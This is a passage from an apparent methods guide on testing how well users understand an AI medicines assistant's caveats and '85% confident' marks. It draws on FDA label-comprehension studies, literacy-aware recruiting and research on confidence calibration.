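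If the true rate is 92%, the margin halves and the test needs about 1,670 people. Recruiting another 1,280 people just to detect a two-point margin is expensive, and designers would often do better to spend the money on a clearer message. With 710 participants, as in the naloxone study, a message has about an 80% chance of meeting a 90% pass mark if 93% of the population understands it.

These figures are for the whole sample. The FDA also wants enough participants to assess important subgroups, such as people with limited literacy. Confidence intervals for these subgroups are wider because each subgroup has fewer participants.

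### Passing several messages at once

Label studies usually test several primary messages, and the FDA expects each one to pass, so a strong result on dosage can't make up for a weak one on a dangerous drug interaction.

Requiring every message to pass makes failure more likely, even for a good label. If each of eight messages has a 90% chance of passing and the results are independent, the chance that all eight pass is 0.9⁸, or 43%. If each has an 80% chance, it is 17%. The medicines assistant has five primary messages. If the true rate for each is 94%, it has only about a one-in-three chance of passing all five in a test with 390 people. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 620 people, because each message would need a 95.6% chance of passing.

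In practice the results are not independent, because the same people answer every question. In the naloxone study, those who got "call 911 immediately" wrong also scored about 13% lower on average on unrelated messages. When mistakes cluster in the same people, the messages tend to pass or fail together, so the chance that all of them pass is usually higher than the product of their separate chances. It can't be higher than the chance for the message least likely to pass.

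Companies don't need to adjust the confidence intervals for the number of messages when every message has to pass. A message that users misunderstand still has at most a 2.5% chance of passing, however many others there are. An adjustment is necessary if only one of several messages has to pass, because each message gives another chance to pass by luck.

A company could also improve its chances of passing by calling fewer messages primary, but a message about kidney disease is just as important even if including it makes the study more likely to fail. The honest ways to improve the chances are to test more people and make the screen clearer.

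### Pass marks in other fields

European medicines regulators also require evidence that patients can use the leaflet in the package. Kosovo's medicines agency, AKPPM (2025), publishes a European guideline that describes one way to test a leaflet. Interviews last about 45 minutes at most and usually include 12 to 15 questions. For each question, 90% of participants should be able to find the information, and 90% of those should understand it. Since 90% of 90% is 81%, the guideline sets the pass mark at 16 out of 20 people. Companies can't average the results across questions, but the 16 people who succeed can differ from question to question. Companies may propose other methods and criteria, which regulators consider case by case.

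A test with 20 people can reveal a confusing paragraph, but it can't establish that 80% of patients understand it. If 16 of the 20 answer a question correctly, the exact 95% confidence interval for the true rate goes as low as 56%. A question that only 70% of patients could answer would still pass about 24% of the time. Requiring every question to pass makes the test harder. A leaflet with 15 questions, each of which 90% of patients could answer, would pass only about half the time if the results were independent. The European method suits its main purpose of finding and fixing problems during development. Scoring whether people can find the information would also be useful for AI systems, where a caveat is often below the answer or behind a button.

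Pass marks for safety symbols are similar or lower, but one standard also limits dangerous misreadings. The *Symbol Comprehension Testing Protocol* (1991), written for a project to redraw American safety symbols, reports that the draft standard of the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) called for at least 85% correct answers and at most 5% "critical confusions". These are misreadings that could put someone in danger, such as taking a warning to mean that something is safe. The protocol accepts that symbols for unfamiliar hazards such as lasers and radio waves were unlikely to reach 85% among the general public.

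According to ANSI's *Criteria for Safety Symbols* (2011), a committee preparing the 1998 revision found that some symbols already in the standard had not reached the required 85%. It replaced or deleted most of them and moved borderline cases to an annex. Signs in everyday use can be much worse. In *Safety sign comprehension of fiberboard industry employees*, workers chose the meanings of 22 signs from lists of options, and only five signs scored above 85%.

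The 1989 ISO procedure had a lower mark, 66%, and reported opposite interpretations separately, which at least made the most alarming mistakes visible. In the current series, ISO's *Graphical symbols* (2014) describes how to run the test and leaves each standards body to decide the minimum score. The same approach makes sense for AI systems, because designers of a film recommender and a medicines assistant could use the same test method with different pass marks.

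The drug-label method would be better with a limit on dangerous misreadings, which the FDA's guidance doesn't set. Suppose 363 of 390 people understand what the assistant's 85% mark means, so the message just passes. The other 27 might say "I don't know" or think most of the answers are wrong, in which case they would probably ask a pharmacist. Or all 27 might think a pharmacist has already checked the advice. The comprehension rate is 93.1% in both cases, but in the second case they may take a dangerous combination of drugs.

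With a 5% limit on dangerous misreadings, the designers would have to list those misreadings in advance and count them separately. They should compare the limit with the upper confidence bound, for the same reason that they compare the pass mark with the lower one. In a sample of 390, the limit would then allow at most 11 people to give a dangerous answer.

### Basing the pass mark on harm

The FDA gives no formula for turning a message's clinical importance into a percentage. A rough calculation can at least show what a proposed mark would mean:

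expected harm = people at risk × share who misunderstand × chance that a misunderstanding causes harm

The medicines assistant carries a caveat that its answers are based only on what the user types. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1 million people a year ask it about ibuprofen, and that 5% of them have kidney disease but do not mention it. The assistant tells these 50,000 people that ibuprofen is suitable. Those who understand the caveat check with a pharmacist first, while those who misunderstand it take the drug without checking, and 2% of this second group need hospital treatment as a result. If 10% misunderstand the caveat, the expected number of hospital admissions is 50,000 × 0.10 × 0.02, or 100 a year, and if 5% misunderstand it, the number falls to 50.

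The designers can also work backwards from the most admissions they can accept. If that is 50 a year, no more than 5% of users may misunderstand, so the pass mark should be 95%. Because the mark applies to the lower confidence bound, a pass would give good evidence that the true rate of misunderstanding is below 5%. If the designers expect 97% of users to understand, the test would need about 810 people.

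If 10 million people a year ask about ibuprofen, the same limit of 50 admissions requires a pass mark of 99.5%. The best-understood message in the naloxone study, "give the first dose", reached only 98.2%. Rewording the caveat is therefore unlikely to be enough, and the designers would have to change the product, for example by making the assistant ask about kidney disease before it answers.

It is debatable whether having more users should raise the pass mark. The FDA's guidance mentions only the medical stakes, and a person with kidney disease faces the same risk whether the assistant has 1 million users or 10 million. The total benefits also grow with the number of users. But rewriting and retesting a caveat costs about the same regardless of how many people use the product, and it could prevent more injuries when there are more users. A sensible compromise is to base the minimum mark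 on the risk to each person and expect companies with more users to spend more on exceeding it.

The calculation also depends on what people would do without the product. If all 50,000 people with kidney disease would otherwise have taken ibuprofen without asking anyone, 1,000 of them would have gone to hospital. An assistant whose caveat 90% of the group understand would prevent 900 of those admissions. If they would all have asked a pharmacist who knew about their condition, the same assistant would cause 100 admissions. The FDA made the first kind of comparison for naloxone, assuming the alternative was not giving the drug at all. A company making the same argument for an AI system needs evidence of where its users would otherwise go for advice.

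## Recruiting people who represent the users

The comprehension rate also depends on who takes the test. A company could get many messages to pass without rewording them by recruiting only confident readers.

### How the FDA wants companies to recruit

Anyone can buy a non-prescription drug, so the FDA recommends testing its label on the general population, including people with no interest in the product. Nobody takes the drug during a label comprehension study, so there is little medical reason to exclude people. The agency accepts excluding people who can't read English, and expects companies to justify any other exclusions. In the naloxone study, recruiters turned away adults who might know too much, such as those who had worked in healthcare or market research. They also turned away people who had come without their reading glasses.

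Testers use a short reading test to find people with limited literacy. In the Rapid Estimate of Adult Literacy in Medicine (REALM), people read 66 medical words aloud and score a point for each one they pronounce correctly. The naloxone researchers counted a score of 60 or below as limited literacy. The Test of Functional Health Literacy in Adults (TOFHLA) measures how well people understand passages and numbers, so the FDA suggests it for labels that require readers to work out a dose.

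Asking about schooling is quicker than giving a reading test, but the FDA warns that it is not a reliable substitute. In the FDA's naloxone figures, 134 of the 185 adults with limited literacy had finished high school, and 50 of those had gone on to college or other further study. Of the 93 adults who had not finished high school, 42 had normal literacy.

The FDA does not require random samples, and companies can run their studies in shopping malls. The naloxone researchers found participants through community organisations, online adverts, referrals, and market research firms experienced in recruiting weak readers. A confidence interval accounts for chance differences between samples but can't correct for a recruiting method that misses certain people. Companies should therefore report how they recruited, what share of the people they screened took part, and why they excluded the others.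 They should also report separate comprehension rates for people with normal and limited literacy.

### What the naloxone results looked like by literacy

The researchers aimed for 30% of participants to have limited literacy and ended up with 237 out of 710, or 33%. These are the shares of each group whose responses were correct or acceptable:

| Message | Pass mark | Normal literacy | Limited literacy | Lower bound, limited literacy |
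|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check for an overdose | 85% | 97.9% | 91.6% | 87.3% |
| Give the first dose | 85% | 99.8% | 94.9% | 91.3% |
| Call 911 immediately | 90% | 94.7% | 81.4% | 75.9% |
| Check, give a dose and call 911 (combined) | 85% | 87.9% | 67.5% | 61.2% |
| Repeat the dose every 2–3 minutes if needed | 85% | 97.3% | 86.9% | 81.9% |
| Stay until help arrives | 85% | 95.1% | 83.1% | 77.7% |
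| The product treats opioid overdose | 80% | 98.1% | 93.2% | 89.3% |
| Signs of an overdose | 80% | 98.1% | 87.3% | 82.4% |

FDA reviewers wrote that a drop of about 10% is normal for people with limited literacy. The gap was 13 points for "call 911 immediately" and 20 points for the combined measure. Lenient scoring can also hide a gap. The two groups were only 5 points apart on the question of what the product treats, but the rates were 70.6% and 39.2% when only fully correct responses were counted.

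The overall rate is an average of the two groups' rates, weighted by their shares of the sample:

overall rate = (share with normal literacy × their rate) + (share with limited literacy × their rate)

For "call 911 immediately", this gives 0.666 × 94.7% + 0.334 × 81.4%, or 90.3%, which was too low to pass. If the researchers had tested the same label on 710 people, only 5% of whom had limited literacy, and each group had scored the same as before, the overall rate would have been 0.95 × 94.7% + 0.05 × 81.4%, or about 94%. The lower confidence bound would have been about 92%, above the pass mark of 90%. The message would have passed with a limited-literacy share of up to about 18%. The combined measure would still have narrowly failed with a 5% share.

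### Whether weak readers should have their own pass mark

A separate pass mark for people with limited literacy would prevent a company from passing just by recruiting fewer of them. The FDA does not require this group to pass on its own. The naloxone reviewers noted that people with limited literacy had scored lower "as expected", and said they put more emphasis on comprehension among the drug's likely users. But 32% of the likely users in the study, who were opioid users and their friends and relatives, had limited literacy.

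Holding weak readers to the same pass marks as everyone else would be very strict. In the naloxone study, they would have missed the mark on four of the eight messages. Some companies would respond by writing a clearer label, but others might give up on selling a useful drug without a prescription. A reasonable compromise is to set this group's pass marks ten points lower, in line with the drop the FDA expects. The naloxone label would then have failed on the same two messages as it did overall, and the proportion of weak readers in the sample would not have affected the result.

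The objection to this compromise is that it accepts a higher risk for people who already find labels difficult. Designers can partly address this by applying the same limit on dangerous misreadings to both groups. Weak readers may then be somewhat more likely to say "I don't know", but not much more likely to think a dangerous drug combination is safe.

Setting a separate pass mark for a subgroup means recruiting many people from it. Suppose the medicines assistant has a pass mark of 80% for people with limited literacy, and its designers expect 87% of them to understand each message. The sample-size formula used for the whole sample gives about 230 such people for an 80% chance that one message passes, and about 380 for an 80% chance that all five primary messages pass, assuming the results are independent.

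An ordinary online sample would include far too few people with limited literacy to estimate precisely how well they understand. If they make up 5% of 390 participants, the group contains about 20 people. Even if all 20 answer correctly, the lower bound on the group's rate is only 83%, and a single mistake reduces it to 75%. Giving these 20 people extra weight in the overall rate would not make the estimate for the group more precise.

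### Who takes part in AI studies

Many researchers who study AI systems recruit through Prolific, an online service that pays people to take part in research. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), Zhou, Tu and colleagues used it to recruit 500 American adults for an experiment on warnings about health chatbots. At least 55% had a bachelor's degree, and no more than eight people had left school without a diploma. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), 66% of the 240 participants had degrees. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), an experiment on AI persuasion, 59% of the 274 participants had or were studying for a bachelor's or higher degree, and only two had less than a high-school education.

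In the naloxone study, 14% of the adults had a four-year degree and 16% had not finished high school. The sample was skewed toward people with low incomes, with 60% of the adults coming from households that made less than $20,000, but it included many of the people AI studies tend to miss.

Fluent English speakers and regular AI users are also common in these studies. All 297 participants in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) spoke English as their first language. The 85 participants in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) were all students or graduates aged 19 to 27, recruited through personal networks and university adverts.

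Warren and colleagues surveyed people from a panel run by the polling company YouGov and matched the sample to American adults by age, gender, race and education. This is better than taking whoever signs up first. They also screened out 1,586 people for using AI less than once a month, more than the 1,000 who took part. That makes sense in a study of how users check answers, but it leaves out people who might first use a chatbot on their pharmacy's website. Matching by education also can't guarantee a normal share of weak readers, who may be reluctant to join a panel that sends them written questionnaires.

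Online researchers often prefer experienced participants, but the naloxone researchers turned away adults who had taken part in any study in the past year. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* required at least 100 previous submissions on Prolific and excluded 18 of the 293 people who completed the study (6%) for failing comprehension questions. Such exclusions are sensible in a study of decisions, because people who misunderstand the task produce meaningless data, but in a comprehension test they could remove the people most likely to misunderstand the message. If a team removes 6% of its participants and none of them would have understood the message, a reported comprehension rate of 94% corresponds to a true rate of about 88%.

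Readers often cannot tell who took part in a study. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 121 user studies of explanations. Of these, 61 did not report participants' ages, and only 34 reported how much participants knew about AI. The average study had 95 participants, which is too few for reliable results on most subgroups.

### Which differences between people matter

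The naloxone researchers could compare strong and weak readers because they had given everyone a reading test. Zhou and colleagues measured several other traits, including knowledge of AI and enjoyment of effortful thinking, but not reading skill or numeracy, so it is hard to say how much either would affect people's understanding of an "85% confident" mark. Numeracy probably matters, because users have to work out that about 15 in 100 such answers are wrong. A reading test such as REALM would not identify people who read medical words fluently but struggle with percentages.

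A word test can also miss people who misread instructions. Kim, Suh and colleagues (2022), in *Health Literacy Level and Comprehension of Prescription and Nonprescription Drug Information*, surveyed 375 adults in and around Seoul. Those with low scores on a Korean version of REALM misunderstood many more of the words on non-prescription labels, but this was partly because both measures asked participants whether they knew each word. On multiple-choice questions about prescription instructions, the clearest predictors of mistakes were being older and having less education.

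Knowledge of AI may also matter. Zhou and colleagues tested participants' knowledge of it with two questions, then showed most of them detailed cards about the risks of chatbots. Among people who scored well, those who saw the cards felt more confident about deciding when to rely on AI than those who saw only a standard disclaimer. Among people who scored badly, the cards reduced trust but made no difference to this confidence. These results concern attitudes rather than comprehension, and they come from a set of 15 exploratory tests. Even if none of the traits had any effect, 15 independent tests would have a 54% chance of producing at least one "significant" result.

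In *Explained, yet misunderstood*, Kalff and Simbeck (2025) tested how well 410 human-resources managers in Germany understood a dashboard on which an AI system had ranked job applicants. The managers rated their own AI literacy and answered "yes", "no" or "you can't tell" to five statements about the dashboard. They did this once without an explanation and once with one of three types of explanation.

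The managers who rated their AI literacy highest did worst before seeing any explanation. Their average scores in the three experimental groups were between 2.0 and 2.5 out of 5, compared with 2.7 to 2.9 for those who rated it lowest. Random guessing would give about 1.7. A list of the features behind the ranking raised the average score of managers with high self-rated literacy from 1.98 to 3.35, but made no reliable difference to anyone else's. Some of that gain may be due to chance, because this group's starting score was unusually low. "What if?" explanations, which describe what would have changed the result, reduced the average score of managers with low self-rated literacy from 2.93 to 2.36. Explanations of the general ranking criteria lowered scores at every level of self-rated literacy.

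Designers therefore can't assume that professionals will understand a screen better than the public, or that people who call themselves experts will understand it. If pharmacists will use the medicines assistant at work, they need their own test, with questions about the decisions they make. Self-ratings are a poor way to divide any sample into experts and novices. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) notes that most studies rely on them and recommends more objective measures. *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026) used an objective test with 270 people from Prolific, who averaged 13.5 out of 17.

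Language and culture are less well studied. In *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research*, Peters and Carman (2024) reviewed more than 200 user studies and found that most had sampled only Western populations. They cite psychological research in which Americans tended to explain behaviour by a person's beliefs and character, while people in countries such as India and China gave more weight to social roles and circumstances. They suggest that an explanation like "the classifier thinks so" may therefore work less well outside the West, but they found no study that had tested this.

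### A sample for the medicines assistant

For the final test of the medicines assistant, the designers could recruit about 620 adults, including at least 230 with limited literacy. They could give each person the REALM literacy test, a few numeracy questions and a short factual quiz about AI, and ask about age, first language and how often the person uses chatbots. The numeracy questions should be about something unrelated to the assistant, such as raffle tickets. If they ask how many answers marked "85% confident" would be wrong, they duplicate the comprehension test.

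Only limited literacy and low numeracy need separate pass marks, because both affect whether someone can read the screen. The designers can report results for the other traits without a pass mark and look into any large gaps. One person can belong to several groups, so the sample doesn't have to grow with every trait. But the designers should choose the groups in advance, because if they compare enough groups, one will look bad by chance.

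Online panels can supply some participants. Recruiters could find the rest at pharmacies, libraries and adult-education classes, and bring a tablet so that people don't need their own device. They should include people who never use chatbots. In the naloxone study, people who had never heard of the drug scored about 5 points lower on "call 911 immediately" than those who had, and experience with chatbots might make a similar difference.

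They will also need to make an effort to recruit older people, who tend to take more medicines. Only 31 of the 710 people in the naloxone study and 24 of the 500 in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues were 65 or older, so neither sample is a good model for age.

If teenagers can use the assistant, the designers should test it on them too. The naloxone researchers recruited teenagers with their parents' permission and gave them a version of REALM for teenagers. The teenagers did about as well as the opioid users and their friends and relatives on most messages, and scored 4 to 9 points higher on three.

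People who speak English as a second language belong in the sample if they can read the English text on the screen. If the assistant is also available in Spanish, the designers need a separate test with Spanish readers, because a phrase that is clear in English may be ambiguous in translation.

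## Testing statements of confidence

The medicines assistant shows "85% confident" beside its answer to Sam. Its designers mean that about 85 in 100 answers with this mark give the right main advice, but nothing on the screen rules out other meanings. The designers have to test which meaning people choose and check that the number is accurate.

### Four readings of "85% confident"

In March 2025, Warren and colleagues held hour-long interviews with eight people aged 16 to 29 who used AI at least weekly. Interviewees interpreted stated confidence as the chance that the answer was right or the share of it that was accurate, but they also gave two other interpretations. Some took a percentage as the share of the answer that came from the source it cited. One said that high confidence meant "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that".

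Both readings could mislead Sam. If he thinks 85% measures how closely the answer matches the ibuprofen leaflet, he may not realise that the answer could match perfectly and still be wrong for him, for example because the leaflet is out of date. If he thinks the system has already checked the answer, he has no reason to do anything. Eight young people are too few to show how common each reading is, but they show which readings a test has to detect.

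Most interviewees preferred percentages to labels such as "high confidence" because numbers seemed more exact. A few objected that a percentage is vague without an explanation of what it represents.

Weather forecasters have had the same problem for decades. Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, asked pedestrians in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York what that forecast means. The standard meaning is that it rains on 3 in 10 days with weather like today's. A majority chose this meaning only in New York. In the European cities, people preferred "it will rain 30% of the time", followed by "in 30% of the area". Both interpretations turn a chance into a share, as does the idea that 85% of an answer's content is right.

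According to the researchers, this happens because a probability for a single event does not specify the class of events it refers to. People may learn the class from long exposure to forecasts, but this is not guaranteed. *20 chance of rain 100 chance of innumeracy*, an article about a study of 450 American college students, quotes the psychologist Susan Joslyn as saying that only about half the population knows what a 20% chance of rain means. Confidence marks on chatbot answers are much newer than forecasts, so designers should not expect users to work out the class themselves.

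### Confidence marks and first impressions

Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American AI users and found that 81% had noticed a false or inaccurate chatbot answer in the previous 30 days. Only 39 people said they never checked answers, and 14 said they always did. Nearly everyone was therefore choosing which answers to check, and confidence marks are meant to help with that choice.

In the experiment with 5,151 people, each participant spent at least 30 seconds looking at one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of labetalol, a blood-pressure drug. Some participants saw a correct answer and others a wrong one. The wrong labetalol answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg.

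The researchers compared six versions of the screen. One had no indicator. Three showed confidence, one as a small label ("high" or "low"), one as the same label in a more prominent bubble, and one as a percentage (85% or 30%). The other two showed icons for the answer's sources, either alone or with a sentence expressing high or low confidence. Participants rated the answer and the chatbot, learned whether the answer was correct, and then rated the chatbot again.

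Before learning whether an answer was correct, participants who saw a high-confidence indicator rated its accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 on average, and those who saw a low-confidence indicator rated it at 3.62. Correct answers averaged 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63, a gap of about the same size. Differences between the six versions were also small. The largest reliable difference in trust was 0.16 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual ratings vary), between source icons and percentages, which scored lowest. After participants learned which answers were correct, trust did not differ reliably between the versions, but it was 1.9 standard deviations higher for correct answers than for wrong ones.

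Answers with low-confidence indicators averaged 3.62, which is surprisingly high because it is above the middle of the scale. If everyone had taken "30%" or "low confidence" to mean the answer was probably wrong, and believed it, the average should have been well below 3. Perhaps people overlooked the indicator, misread it, or understood it but trusted their own judgement more. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because it measured perceptions, not comprehension.

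The ratings would also be a poor guide to choosing a design. Users initially trusted confidence labels the most and percentages the least. A designer who wanted trust would therefore choose a label such as "high confidence", which gives users no number to compare with the system's record.

### Tone, length and detail

People also infer confidence from the answer itself. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 Americans read AI-written explanations of answers to test and trivia questions, then estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The researchers knew each model's internal confidence, a probability calculated from its output scores, but did not show it to participants.

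When people read the models' usual explanations, they overestimated how often the answers were right. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. The models then wrote versions of the explanations in low-, medium- and high-confidence language. When the language matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were closer to that confidence, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

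The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, which are now old, and newer ones may write differently. But the effect of length comes from how people read, and it matters for any test of a confidence mark. Designers could show one group a short answer and another group a long one, both marked 85%, and ask each group how many such answers would be wrong. If the group with the long answer gives a lower number, length is affecting how people read the mark.

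An earlier experiment shows why better decisions don't prove comprehension. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered yes-or-no medical questions, most of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When some of the engine's answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but…", participants agreed with it 74.8% of the time, compared with 80.9% when none did. Their accuracy rose from 63.9% to 72.8%. Phrases such as "It's not clear, but…" had smaller effects that were not statistically reliable.

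However, the researchers had added the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate which answers were wrong. Half of the engine's answers were wrong, so almost any extra doubt would have helped. Someone who correctly understood a hedge to mean that this answer was less reliable than the others would have believed something false.

Kim and colleagues asked participants why they thought the system expressed uncertainty. Of the 186 who had seen hedges, 102 said the system could not answer the question properly, for example because it had found conflicting information. Ten said the question was inherently difficult, and five thought the system was encouraging them to check. A few thought it was avoiding legal liability or trying to seem more human. People who see a hedge as a way to avoid legal liability have little reason to treat one answer differently from another, so a comprehension test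 should count that interpretation separately.

Some systems now show uncertainty for parts of an answer. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared three ways of displaying uncertainty with no display at all, in an experiment with 192 people and eight difficult medical questions. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer. Another saw a diagram of the claims for and against the answer, each with its own score. A third saw the answer with uncertain words highlighted in red, based on the probability the model had assigned to each word.

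People who saw the diagram opened the answer's links on about 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people with no display, and they also searched the web less. The researchers suggest that people treated the diagram as a substitute for outside checking. That would be a new form of the belief that a confident answer has already been checked, although this diagram showed doubt. People who saw highlighted words agreed with the AI more often, on 73% of questions compared with 67%. None of the displays made people's answers reliably more accurate.

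The highlighting is easy to misread. A model may give similar probabilities to two words that mean the same thing, so a word can be red even when the fact is not in doubt. One participant wrote, "I did not understand how the certainty was determined". The study recruited people with degrees and experience of AI, so the general public may find such displays even harder to understand. Designers who want to mark individual words or claims therefore need a separate communication objective for what the colour means.

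### Words and numbers

If the assistant writes that its advice is "likely" to be right instead of giving a percentage, people will disagree widely about what it means. One person may take "likely" to mean a chance of at least 50% and another at least 75%, according to a research review, *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*.

Experts also disagree about what "likely" means. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, a study of avalanche warnings in Scotland, found that users' estimates for "likely" ranged from below 10% to 100%. Of 19 professional forecasters, 10 put it at 50% or less. One took "triggering is likely" to mean that 8 in 100 slopes would avalanche. That may be reasonable for someone who considers 8% a high risk of being buried, but a skier who takes "likely" to mean "more likely than not" would badly misunderstand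 that forecaster.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change tried to solve the problem by defining its terms. In its reports, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, and "very likely" at least 90%. Psychologists led by David Budescu found that ordinary readers still took such words to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Readers' interpretations were closer to the intended meaning when the numbers appeared beside the words.

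The meaning of a probability word also depends on context. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) describes research in which people took "possible" to mean a higher probability for deafness than for insomnia, although the two conditions were equally common. A medicines assistant that used the same word for the likelihood of every side effect would therefore convey different probabilities for mild and serious ones.

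An AI system may also use words of confidence differently from its readers. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to give a number from 0 to 100 for each of 11 expressions, and compared the results with averages from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people, and their numbers matched people's for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The biggest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 among the models and 37 among people.

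Most models also gave "unlikely" and "improbable" higher probabilities than people did. If a model writes that a side effect is unlikely, a patient may infer a lower risk than the probability the model assigns to that word. However, the human averages are decades old and the models rated each expression outside a sentence, so the size of the gap in real conversations is uncertain.

The researchers also gave each model a number, asked for a matching expression, and later asked the same model what number that expression represented. GPT-5.5's answers were within 4.5 points of the original number on average. Four smaller models missed by more than 25 points, which is worse than answering 50 every time. If a company replaces the model behind its assistant, "unlikely" could therefore stand for a different number even though users see the same word.

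People's understanding of a confidence statement is easier to score when the statement is a number, because the number determines the correct answer. If answers are marked 85%, people should expect about 15 in 100 to be wrong. Testers can't score a reply of "30 in 100" for answers marked "likely" until the designers have decided what range the word covers.

Ulmer and colleagues point out, however, that numbers can suggest more precision than the evidence supports, and that people with low numeracy may misinterpret them. People also tend to treat multiples of five as approximate, which is a good reason to accept replies somewhat above or below 15. For the medicines assistant, a percentage with a short definition is the better starting point, and the test should show whether weak readers understand it.

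### Whether the number is true

Even if everyone understands a confidence mark, it will mislead them unless it matches how often the answers are right. Many systems are poorly calibrated. Ulmer and colleagues tested five commercial models and found calibration errors of up to 44 percentage points.

In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) studied hedges such as "probably" and "I'm not entirely sure". They collected people's numerical ratings of hedged sentences and trained a small program to predict those ratings. They could then compare how confident a model's answers would sound to a reader with how often the answers were right. Most models did poorly, including GPT-5. On a set of short factual questions, GPT-5 mini had an average calibration error of 48 points. Telling it to hedge when unsure reduced the error to 34 points, which is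 still far too much for advice about medicines.

A system can report its internal confidence faithfully even when that confidence is misplaced. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) tested how faithfully seven models do this in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*. Most of the models write out their reasoning before answering. The researchers scored how decisive each step of the text sounded and compared it with estimates of the model's internal confidence at that step. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the reasoning models mostly scored between 0.64 and 0.78. Instructions to express confidence faithfully, which had helped other models in earlier research, made almost no difference to the match.

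Training a model to reason at length could worsen the match between how confident it sounds and its internal confidence. In one comparison on graduate-level questions, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with this training sounded much less decisive than the original (0.46 versus 0.80), yet one estimate of its internal confidence was slightly higher (0.89 versus 0.84). Its text contained more hesitation and self-correction, which a reader could have mistaken for lower internal confidence.

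It is also unclear what "internal confidence" is. Gani and colleagues estimated it in three ways: from the probabilities of the words, from the model's internal activity, and from how often the model produced a consistent step when they ran it again. The estimate from word probabilities correlated at 0.63 with how decisive the text sounded, but the estimate from repeated runs correlated at only 0.10. A company can't simply display the model's own confidence if that figure depends so heavily on how it is estimated.

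The designers of the medicines assistant can therefore group its answers by the model's stated confidence, or by any other internal score, and mark each answer with the share of its group that the pharmacists judge right. They shouldn't print the model's stated confidence as the mark. The share describes the assistant's record with similar answers, and designers can check it without settling what the model "really" believes.

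Withholding answers that are likely to be wrong is simpler than marking how confident the system is in them, but it can also remove many correct answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives the example of a well-calibrated system that is wrong 25% of the time. To reduce its error rate to 5% by withholding low-confidence answers, it would have to discard more than half of its correct ones. Until systems can better separate right answers from wrong ones, a useful assistant will show some wrong answers, and users will need to understand the marks of confidence.

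### Testing calibration and comprehension together

A confidence statement needs two tests, one of whether it is accurate and one of whether people understand it, because it can pass either test and fail the other. The table shows what happens when people receive 100 answers marked "85% confident". Some read the mark as intended and expect 15 wrong answers. Others think it means that somebody has checked every answer, and expect none to be wrong.

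| Accuracy of answers marked 85% | Reader expects 15 wrong | Reader expects none wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 85 in 100 are right | 15 are wrong, as expected | 15 are wrong, all unexpected |
| 60 in 100 are right | 40 are wrong, 25 more than expected | 40 are wrong, all unexpected |

If an AI system states 85% confidence but only 60 in 100 answers are right, readers could score 100% on comprehension and still get 25 more wrong answers than they expected. They would be worse informed than people who misread an accurate figure and get 15 more wrong answers than they expected. A perfect comprehension score is therefore no evidence of safety when the stated confidence is inaccurate.

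The two errors add up. Let r be the accuracy that a reader expects, s the accuracy that the mark states, and a the actual accuracy:

r − a = (r − s) + (s − a)

The first bracket is the comprehension error and the second is the calibration error. In the bottom right cell, r is 100%, s is 85% and a is 60%, so comprehension accounts for 15 of the 40 points and calibration for the other 25. Better wording can remove only the 15 points that come from comprehension.

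The errors can also cancel out. Suppose a sceptical user assumes that companies exaggerate and takes "85%" to mean about 60%. If the system's actual accuracy is 60%, the user's expectation is about right. A study that only compared people's expectations with the system's accuracy would count this user as well informed, whereas a comprehension test would detect the misunderstanding. The comprehension result is the more useful warning, because if the company later corrects its confidence figures, the same user will wrongly distrust good advice. Testers should therefore measure and report the two errors separately.

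Calibration also has to hold for the questions that matter most. Suppose pharmacists review 400 answers marked 85% and judge 340 of them right, which is exactly 85%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 81% to 88%. Suppose also that 300 of the answers were about coughs and colds, of which 280 were right, and 100 were about combining medicines, of which only 60 were right. The mark is then accurate on average but greatly overstates the reliability of advice about combining medicines, like Sam's. As with the rain forecast, the designers have to say which class of answers the 85% covers, then check that it is true for the dangerous classes within it.

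They can set a limit for this in advance, as they do for comprehension. For example, they could require the lower confidence bound on the accuracy of drug-combination answers marked 85% to be at least 80%. If the true accuracy is 85%, they would need about 470 answers for an 80% chance of passing, according to the sample-size formula used for comprehension. Checking the answers takes pharmacists' time, but without this check, a good comprehension result could lead people to trust an inaccurate confidence figure.

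The designers should limit both underconfidence and overconfidence, with a stricter limit on overconfidence. Warren and colleagues suggest that cautious indicators may be preferable, since trust fell especially sharply when a confident answer turned out to be wrong. Some caution is sensible when there is little evidence, but if answers marked 60% are almost always right, users may learn to ignore the mark.

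### Three questions for the medicines assistant

The first two questions in the table use Sam's screen, which shows "85% confident" beside the advice to choose a different painkiller. The third uses another screen, where the same mark accompanies the assistant's answer that Priya can take a cold remedy with her blood thinners. Nobody checks individual answers before users see them.

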